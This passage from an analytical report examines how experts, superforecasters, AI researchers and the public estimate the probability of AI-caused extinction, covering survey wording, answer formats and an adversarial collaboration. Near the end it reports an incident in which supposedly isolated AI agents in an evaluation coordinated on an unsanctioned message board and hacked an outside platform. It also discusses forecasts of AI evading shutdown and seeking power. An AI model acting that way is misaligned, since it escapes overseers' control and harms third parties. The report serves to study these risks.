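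Wave 9 also included questions that will resolve soon enough to help check the forecasters' accuracy. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because the company had already released them. On cybercrime, the median expert expects losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. If losses fall far outside that range, that will be a modest reason to trust the panel's other forecasts less.

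### Surveys of AI researchers

Tournaments and panels take each participant many hours, so they reach a few hundred experts at most. Surveys reach thousands, but respondents give each one only a few minutes' thought. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times since 2016. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

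The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minority with very high estimates pulls the mean far above the typical researcher's answer. The question has no deadline and covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so the 5% isn't comparable with the XPT's 3%.

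Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist perspective. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies to this kind of criticism and notes that the survey included four versions of the question. The medians were fairly stable, at 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. The version with the higher median asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". That is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome in the general question, so it can't be more likely than the general outcome. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

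All four versions bring up a terrible outcome and ask for a number. A researcher who never thinks about extinction still has to write something down, and 5% may feel like a polite way to say "probably not". The obvious alternative is an open question. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and let them describe their worries in their own words, partly to see whether a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices" represented them. This avoids planting the idea of extinction, but someone who puts 5% on extinction may still write about fraud or job losses, because those seem certain to happen. The answers show what is on researchers' minds, but they can't be converted into probabilities.

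The date of the answers also matters. The researchers answered in the summer of 2024, before companies released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The paper came out in March 2026, a year after Tech Brew (2025) covered the results. The 2023 figures are older still, yet people still quote them in the present tense.

A more recent survey points to growing unease. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. This is a view about policy and doesn't reveal how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the probability at 2% could want a slowdown because they find that risk intolerable or because they worry about unemployment,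 while someone who puts it at 20% could oppose one because they expect less careful developers to take the lead.

Kauk has also put the 2023 question, word for word, to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. The models learned from much the same text, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters of some kind. More expensive models tended to give higher figures, rising from about 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13% at the expensive end, but price is only a rough guide to ability. Unlike the models on the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel, Kauk's had no access to the web.

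### Polls that use words

Pollsters rarely ask the public for a percentage. They usually offer a list of phrases, which brings back the problem that Sherman Kent found in 1951. The table lists some results from the United States.

| Pollster and date | What the respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
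| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to advance beyond human control | 63% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports the YouGov figures, which come from a survey of 1,770 adults. In that survey, 53% called the event at least somewhat likely, but people can think something is likely without fearing it, so the title overstates the result. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

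Public First questioned 2,064 adults within a week of Evan Hubinger's post about AI killing all humans. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". "Almost certain" describes how likely an event is, but "significant" and "moderate" describe how large a risk is, which people judge partly by what is at stake. A 5% chance is negligible for rain but very significant for extinction. The median AI researcher could reasonably have chosen "significant" or "moderate", as 46% of Americans did, so the poll is poor evidence that the public is more worried than researchers are.

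The answers of the 17% who said "almost certain" are harder to explain. Intelligence analysts usually take the phrase to mean about 90%. If these respondents did too, the public's average probability would be at least about 15% (0.17 × 90%), even if everyone else said zero. It seems more likely that many of them were expressing alarm than estimating a probability.

We can check this against LEAP, because its members of the public give numbers. Their median for an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 was 35%. The end of humanity would meet that threshold, so the median participant can't consistently give more than 35% to AI destroying humanity by 2050. This is compatible with a majority of YouGov's respondents calling such destruction "likely" only if they were thinking of a later date, the two samples differ, or "somewhat likely" can mean less than one in three.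 All three may be partly true. Asking for numbers doesn't remove every difficulty, since people can give very different answers when asked for odds instead of percentages.

Polls about policy are easier to interpret, though wording matters there too. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The AP-NORC figure, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), falls near the middle. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because of the benefits, 48% chose the pause. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A politician could cite these polls in support of a slowdown,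 but none of them measures how likely Americans think a catastrophe is.

### Who agrees to answer

Differences in wording can't explain all the variation in estimates, because different groups give very different answers to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers that an audience at Harvard University gave to an adapted version of the question researchers were asked in 2023. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60% and the mean was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The organisers had added a phrase about AI development continuing unimpeded, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later, all of which may have raised the answers. But the main reason is probably that the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, so they weren't a random sample.

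Professionals are self-selected too, since few people would devote a career to preventing something they considered a one-in-a-thousand risk. Before a summit on AI safety and existential risk in February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The XPT's experts were also partly self-selected. About 42% had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

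Selection can also work in the other direction, since someone who expects AI to end the world may refuse to help build it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Company employees may know something that academics don't, because they work with unreleased models, or people who already expected explosive growth may have been keener to join. Interviewing people once can't separate these explanations, but asking them before they take the job and again two years later might.

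Large surveys have a milder version of the problem. Only about 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part. If the other 85% would have given a mean of 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be 0.15 × 16.2% + 0.85 × 5%, or 6.7%, less than half the published figure. That is an extreme assumption, and Grace and colleagues reduced the risk of such a gap by paying participants and revealing little about the questions in advance, so people had few clues about whether the survey would suit their views. An invitation with "existential risk" in its subject line would give them such a clue.

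### Whether the sceptics know the arguments

Researchers who worry about AI risk often suspect that their colleagues haven't read the case for concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for evidence of this in a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated their familiarity with several concepts and their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

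The answers formed two loose clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that an off switch will work. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The least worried participants also knew the least about AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems would seek resources and protect themselves whatever their goals are. (Field's summary says that only 21% had heard of the term, which doesn't fit with the 37% who, on the detailed figures, knew at least a little about it.)

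Being worried about AI makes people more likely to read the arguments, so a link between familiarity and worry doesn't by itself show that reading the arguments causes worry. Some of the test terms also come close to testing whether a person belongs to the community concerned about AI risk. For example, "coherent extrapolated volition" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for giving AI the values people would have if they knew more, and a person is unlikely to come across it without spending time in that community. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, with which Field was affiliated. The averages Field reports for safety researchers are probably based on only seven people, since every one is a whole number of sevenths.

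The XPT is a better test of whether ignorance of the arguments explains low estimates, and its results count against that explanation. The superforecasters spent four months with experts who had strong incentives to explain the arguments to them, and they still put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38%. Unfamiliarity may explain why a busy machine-learning professor dismisses the risk in a five-minute survey, but it doesn't explain why estimates differ among people who have read and debated the same arguments.

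Field's results also show that we can learn little about people's probabilities from the statements they agree with. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Those answers aren't necessarily contradictory, because someone who thinks the probability is 1% but keeps hearing 20% should agree with both.

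### Counting past cases or reasoning from theory

Superforecasters are known for starting with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened, and then adjusting it. AI experts who worry about extinction usually start from a theory of how advanced systems will behave. This could explain much of the gap, because the base rate for human extinction is very low. Our species has survived for about 3,000 centuries. Given this record, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, gives a chance of 1 in 3,002 per century, or about 0.03%.

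The superforecasters' median estimate for AI alone was more than ten times that, so they were clearly doing more than counting past cases. They had good reason to, since none of those 3,000 centuries contained a machine that could outthink people. A worried expert might prefer a different set of cases, such as what happened to other human species after ours spread, and would get a far higher base rate. Choosing between the two sets requires a theory about what AI is most like, so even counting depends partly on theory.

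Superforecasters also now seem to expect AI to improve quickly. In the spring of 2026, LEAP participants forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the medians as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument had shown the same pattern.

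The remaining disagreement, between Carlsmith and Soares, is about how people will react to smaller disasters. In their written reasons for Wave 9, some forecasters expected such disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, while others doubted that a catastrophe would stop short of that threshold. There are past cases to study in aviation, nuclear power, medicines and epidemics, but knowing how to train a language model is little help in judging them. The relevant experts here may be people who have studied how governments behave after accidents and near misses, and surveys of AI researchers leave nearly all of them out.

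## Asking for the number: answer formats and framing

As a comparison for the XPT, its organisers recruited 912 college graduates online and asked them for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'. When the organisers asked the same group again in a different format, the median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The tournament's experts and superforecasters had differed by a factor of eight on extinction from AI.

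### One group, two answers

This time respondents first saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in X to give a "1-in-X" chance of, for example, human extinction by 2100.

| Median answer for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | First divided by second |
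|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government would need to know which probability the public believes before using either.

Percentages may be a poor format for small risks. Most percentages people meet in daily life are between 1 and 99, so someone who means "almost certainly not" may write 1% or 2%. In an earlier American survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the most common answer for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was about 15%. Ezra Karger gave 80,000 Hours another example, from a podcast interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission.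 Khan said she was an optimist about the risk of extinction from AI, but when the journalist asked if that meant there was no chance of it, she said it was not zero, maybe 15%.

A theory that the economist Kip Viscusi proposed in 1989 suggests how this could happen. It holds that people blend the probability of a risk with a reference point they started from. For a yes-or-no question, 50% is a natural starting point. Someone who gave it only a tenth of the weight would turn a one-in-a-million risk into

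0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.0001% ≈ 5%.

LMU's *New Publication in Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* (2026) describes an experiment that supports the theory and connects it to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. The theory is about risky decisions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about extinction forecasts.

The second format also had anchors. When Karger's team removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number left on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they had been shown. The medians are also hard to believe as estimates. A species with a 1-in-15-million chance of dying out every 77 years would last more than a billion years on average, several times as long as mammals have existed. The XPT's superforecasters put extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000,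 roughly 650 times the public's figure for all causes.

The examples are a likelier cause of the drop than the "1 in X" form, which probably doesn't explain it by itself. Denes-Raj and colleagues found in three experiments that people judge a 1 in 20 chance to be smaller than a 10 in 200 chance. If "1 in X" makes a chance feel smaller than it is, people trying to match a number to a feeling should choose a *larger* chance in that format.

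The survey can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples, because the organisers introduced both at the same time. Some respondents may also have taken the second request as a hint that their first answer was too high. A better experiment would randomly assign people to answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples, and vary how rare the examples are.

Even so, most of these respondents probably didn't have a definite probability in mind. They seem to have had a steadier sense of how the risk from AI compared with the risk from all causes. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds.

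Inferring people's probabilities from their behaviour wouldn't solve the problem. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes how people tend to overestimate rare events when judging them but give them too little weight when making choices. In its field study, people believed immediately after a suicide bombing that the risk had gone down, yet they behaved more cautiously.

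It is unclear how far this applies to experts and superforecasters. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, his team had not yet tried the second format on them. The superforecasters' 0.0043% suggests that they, at least, can use percentages far below 1%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training might reduce the effect. They add that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures, so further examples of rare events are unlikely to make them give radically lower ones. But even a much smaller effect would matter, because the gap between the two groups would disappear if a new format lowered the experts' median by a factor of ten and left the superforecasters' unchanged.

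### Four ways to ask AI researchers about extinction

Wording affects AI researchers' answers too. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each person one of three questions about extinction, so any large difference between the answers should come from the wording. Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

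| What respondents gave a probability for | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 20.5% | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | not asked | 14.4% | 5% |
| The long-run effect of such machines is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 14% | 9% | 5% |

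In both years, respondents gave higher answers to the question about loss of control than to the general one, although loss of control is the narrower outcome. In 2023 the two means differed by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The doubling of the median makes the effect look bigger than it is. Most people give round numbers, so a median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 51.4% for the question about control and no lower than 41.2% for the other two, so a difference of at most about ten points in that share doubled the median.

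The wording "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" is also easy to misread as the probability of extinction *if* humans can't control the systems, and some respondents may have done so. Someone who puts 20% on losing control, and 50% on extinction if that happens, should answer 10%, but would answer 50% if they misread the question this way. Asking for the two probabilities separately would avoid this.

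The mean was only 1.8 points lower with a 100-year deadline than without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents may have expected nearly all the risk to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the date.

The largest difference was between the broader question and the three about extinction, which were answered by mostly the same people. Their average probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, but their average across the three extinction questions was about 16.6%. If anything, the broader question should have produced the higher number, because it told respondents to assume that the machines would exist, and "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction. The format probably explains much of the difference. The broader question had respondents divide 100% among several outcomes, some of them good, so giving more to an extremely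 bad outcome meant giving less to the others. The extinction questions asked about extinction alone and didn't require this trade-off.

The choice of question also affects whether researchers seem to have become less worried over time. Between 2022 and 2023, their mean probability for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while their mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI hardly changed.

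### Asking for a year or for a probability

Framing also affects forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half for the probability that it would be feasible within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40. Both formats give points on the same curve of probability over time, so the answers should match. But for machines that outperform people at every task, respondents who gave years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, while those who gave probabilities reached it after 34.

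Anchoring may explain part of the gap, since people shown a list that runs to 40 years could take that as a reasonable time to wait. People may also avoid high probabilities. Someone whose best guess is 20 years may think 30% is a suitably cautious answer for that date, but has to name a date if asked when the probability reaches 50%.

This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change in the combined forecast, which moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Switching from one format to the other between the surveys could have hidden that change or made it look more than twice as large. The researchers used both formats and weighted them equally because they didn't know which was more accurate.

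*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* gives some support to fixing the probabilities. Its participants answered 36 forecasting questions in both formats, and internal consistency was considerably stronger when the probabilities were fixed, meaning that a person who did well on some questions was more likely to do well on the rest. Researchers would therefore need fewer questions to identify good forecasters. However, this doesn't establish that 17 years was a better forecast than 34.

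The 69-year gap between the forecast dates for automating every task and automating every occupation is harder to explain. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job soon after, if not at once. Slow adoption shouldn't matter either, because both questions were explicitly about what was feasible, though some respondents may have overlooked this. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before estimating when all jobs could be automated, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may have made full automation seem further away.

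### A procedure for small probabilities

These results suggest asking more than once and keeping every answer. Researchers have tried most of the following steps separately:

1. Ask for the overall risk as a percentage, without examples, and allow as many decimal places as people want.
2. Let people practise on rare events with known frequencies, and show them the correct answers.
3. Show reference events from common to extremely rare, and ask which two the risk falls between.
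4. Ask again in the form "1 in X". Put this answer beside the first, with each written both ways, and ask for a final figure.
5. Ask about other dates and outcomes, and point out any contradictions.
6. Ask for reasons, including the reason for any large change.

The question about overall risk comes first because asking about separate causes beforehand can change the answer. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original experiments behind the finding that people judge an outcome less likely once they learn the probability of each path to it. Much of the effect came from a few people who gave extremely low answers. A researcher who asks about separate causes first should check whether a few such answers are lowering the average.

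Practice questions can reveal estimates that are too low as well as too high. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Her first guess was at least twenty times too low, so reference events don't always push estimates down. Karger acknowledged that one success doesn't show that reference events help on average. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was running a large experiment on this. In early results from a few hundred people, some ways of asking gave more accurate answers than others.

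Coin tosses make good reference events because people can understand them without knowing any statistics about deaths. The chance of five heads in a row is 1 in 32, ten in a row is about 1 in 1,000, and twenty in a row is about 1 in a million. On this scale, the public's 2% for extinction from AI lies between five and six heads in a row, and 1 in 30 million is about twenty-five heads in a row. The list should extend well below any plausible answer, so that people who choose the last item stand out.

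The coherence check in step 5 compares a person's answers across dates, causes and levels of severity. In the 2023 survey, 196 people, or 7%, gave lower probabilities for later dates than for earlier ones. Grace and colleagues deleted those answers, which is reasonable in a large survey, but an interviewer can ask what the person meant.

Suppose a respondent gives the first answers in this table.

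| Event | First answer | Problem | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 4% | None | 4% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 3% | Lower than for 2050 | 7% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 5%, then 1 in 2,000 | The two answers differ a hundredfold, and 5% is more than the 3% for a milder disaster | 0.5% |
| Humans go extinct from any cause by 2100 | 4% | Lower than for AI alone | 0.6% |

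When the interviewer points out that her risk estimate falls over time, she explains that she took "by 2100" to mean "between 2050 and 2100". Adding her estimates for the two periods gives 7%. (Seven people in the 2023 survey may have made the same mistake, since their probabilities fell over time and added up to 100%.) She also took "any cause" to mean any cause other than AI.

The hundredfold difference takes longer to resolve. She says she meant 5% only as a small number, and is surprised that it is more likely than five heads in a row. But 1 in 2,000, or about eleven heads in a row, seems too low to her for a technology that might hunt down survivors. She settles on 1 in 200, which is between seven and eight heads. She reconsiders the other causes on the same scale and gives them 0.1%, for a total of 0.6%.

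The new answers no longer contradict one another, but she should check what they imply. Dividing 0.5% by 7% gives about 7%, so she expects roughly one in fourteen of these AI disasters to end in extinction. Her estimate of the annual risk also drops after 2050, from about 0.17% to 0.06%. That makes sense if she expects safety measures to improve. If she has no such reason to expect a drop, she should raise the figure for 2100 or lower the one for 2050.

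The same arithmetic works on published forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. A forecaster who gave both answers could give AGI by then at most a 38% chance, because 38% of 1% is already the full 0.38%. A separate panel of superforecasters, who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, gave it 40%. All these figures are medians and the panels were different, so no forecaster necessarily contradicted themselves, but it would be worth asking them how much risk they see from AGI that arrives after 2070.

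If the respondent in the example divided all four of her final answers by a hundred, they would still pass the check. Only the reference events and her reasons connect her answers to a scale, and a different list of events might have led her to a different figure. The researcher should therefore publish her first answers, the list and her reasons along with the final 0.5%. If she had still been torn between 5% and 1 in 2,000, recording the whole range would be more honest than choosing a number for her.

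## Bringing opposed camps together to find where they differ

Careful questioning can make one person's probabilities consistent, but it doesn't explain why an equally careful person gives a probability two hundred times as high. One way to find out is an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together and try to agree in advance on what evidence would move each side towards the other. A neutral moderator often checks that each side describes the other's position fairly. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, and used VOI and VOD to rank the questions it produced.

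### Eight weeks of argument

The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers found this second group largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and chose people they expected to put the risk above 10%.

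Before the discussions began, the sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

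The table shows their probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a near-permanent collapse.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so their estimates didn't move in a clear direction. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments explain little of this change. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said that policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk better than they had expected, or that useful regulation now looked more likely. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another of the six cited a better understanding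 of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which they could more plausibly have learned from the discussion.

Much of the same team published *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The paper covers two studies, and the main result of both was that neither the AI experts nor the forecasters changed their long-term estimates, although both groups could name questions whose answers by 2030 would affect those estimates.

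### Whether the two sides understood each other

After the XPT, some readers suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this explanation and three others: that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that they disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

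At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments for each position. The concerned group described the sceptical case much as the sceptics did, saying that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern rests mostly on theory. The sceptics were just as good at describing the concerned group's worries about rapid progress, careless developers and the difficulty of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

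This rules out crude misunderstanding, but the test is fairly easy to pass because people can list the arguments for a position without seeing why anyone finds them convincing. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The sceptics also did much more of the studying. Besides the essays, they had three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The project is therefore better evidence that more study of the opposing case wouldn't persuade these sceptics than that it wouldn't persuade the concerned group.

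### The best shared question

Pairing each sceptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. For 49 of them, the question expected to reduce their disagreement most was whether METR or a similar evaluator will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. That count combines two versions of the question. The next most common top question ranked first for only seven pairs.

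Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the crux with a typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that an evaluator finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

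Using a compromise probability of 22% for the crux, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. They seem to have taken the 5% from their logarithmic measure of disagreement and applied it to percentage points. Weighting the two gaps directly gives

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6,

or 21.7 without rounding the compromise. Either way, the best question in the study would remove only about one point of a disagreement of more than twenty.

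Even that point depends on whose probability we use. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today. If Blake and Yael agreed on how likely the abilities were, neither would expect the gap in percentage points to change, since consistent estimates don't rise or fall on average. Blake's probability gives a narrower expected gap only because Blake thinks the abilities are less likely than Yael does.

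The two sides would mostly move in the same direction rather than meet in the middle. The most likely way for them to get closer is for evaluators not to find the abilities by 2030, which would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 22.8%. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an evaluator did find them, but the median sceptic gave that only a 1% chance.

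Some concerned participants would be less worried by such a finding, because it would show that evaluators can catch dangerous abilities in time. Others would be more worried, because dangerous systems would be arriving sooner. One sceptic, James, thought the finding needn't lead to disaster, since the abilities might be weak and people would probably strengthen their safeguards in response.

Opposite interpretations were even more common for a question about whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and the two groups' ranges didn't overlap. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI,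 while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Agreeing on a growth forecast would therefore not bring the two sides together.

### Where the questions stand in late 2026

The deadline for most of the questions is 2030, but some of the forecasts are already out of date. The table gives each group's median answers from 2023.

| Question, for 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if yes: concerned | Risk if yes: sceptics |
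|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% | 0.2% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |

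The mathematical question was answered in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Neither group had expected the answer to tell them much about catastrophe, so neither has to change its estimates of that risk now. But the solution came four years before the deadline, and people who gave it a 10% or 20% chance have reason to re-examine their other forecasts of AI progress.

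The forecasting question also looks likely to resolve "yes", since Scott Alexander judges that AI forecasters already match the best humans on traditional questions. The formal test is a 2030 contest on 100 questions, half of which lack the long data series that make base rates easy to calculate.

The METR question is harder to judge. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. That is alarming, but hacking and coordination aren't enough to resolve the question, which requires an evaluator to conclude that the models can do all three things, including successfully resisting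 shutdown.

The same incident comes closer to meeting the criteria for the question about disabling an AI system. That question's list of power-seeking behaviours includes autonomous hacking, though a panel might not count an attack as autonomous if it grew out of a hacking test. The developer must also try to disable or destroy the system itself, and stopping a test run might not qualify. In 2023 the sceptics put the chance of a yes at only 5%, and they would presumably put it higher today.

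Paul Christiano is one of the five alignment researchers in the last row. His warning in November about an AI takeover suggests that he hasn't halved his estimate. The question could still resolve "yes" without him, since it needs only three of the five. If it resolves "no", the median concerned participant's estimate would rise to about 32%, and most of the sceptics' estimates would stay the same.

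Rosenberg and colleagues identify participants only by alias, so outsiders can't tell whether any have changed their estimates in response to these events. The organisers could ask them now, without waiting for 2030.

### What the two sides expect after 2030

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, while three of the sceptics said it would never happen.

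The sceptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. The remaining tasks might include many important ones, as happened with self-driving cars, whose last few problems took years. Robots might lag far behind software, making it hard for AI to control anything physical. People might also choose not to use the most powerful systems, or find them too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 without being in wide use, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

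That last difference reflects a disagreement about how society responds to danger. Sceptics expected people to notice harmful behaviour early and stop it, while the concerned group expected competition between developers to override caution. The concerned participants were open to evidence on this subject, since signs of a political response were the most common reason they gave for lowering their estimates.

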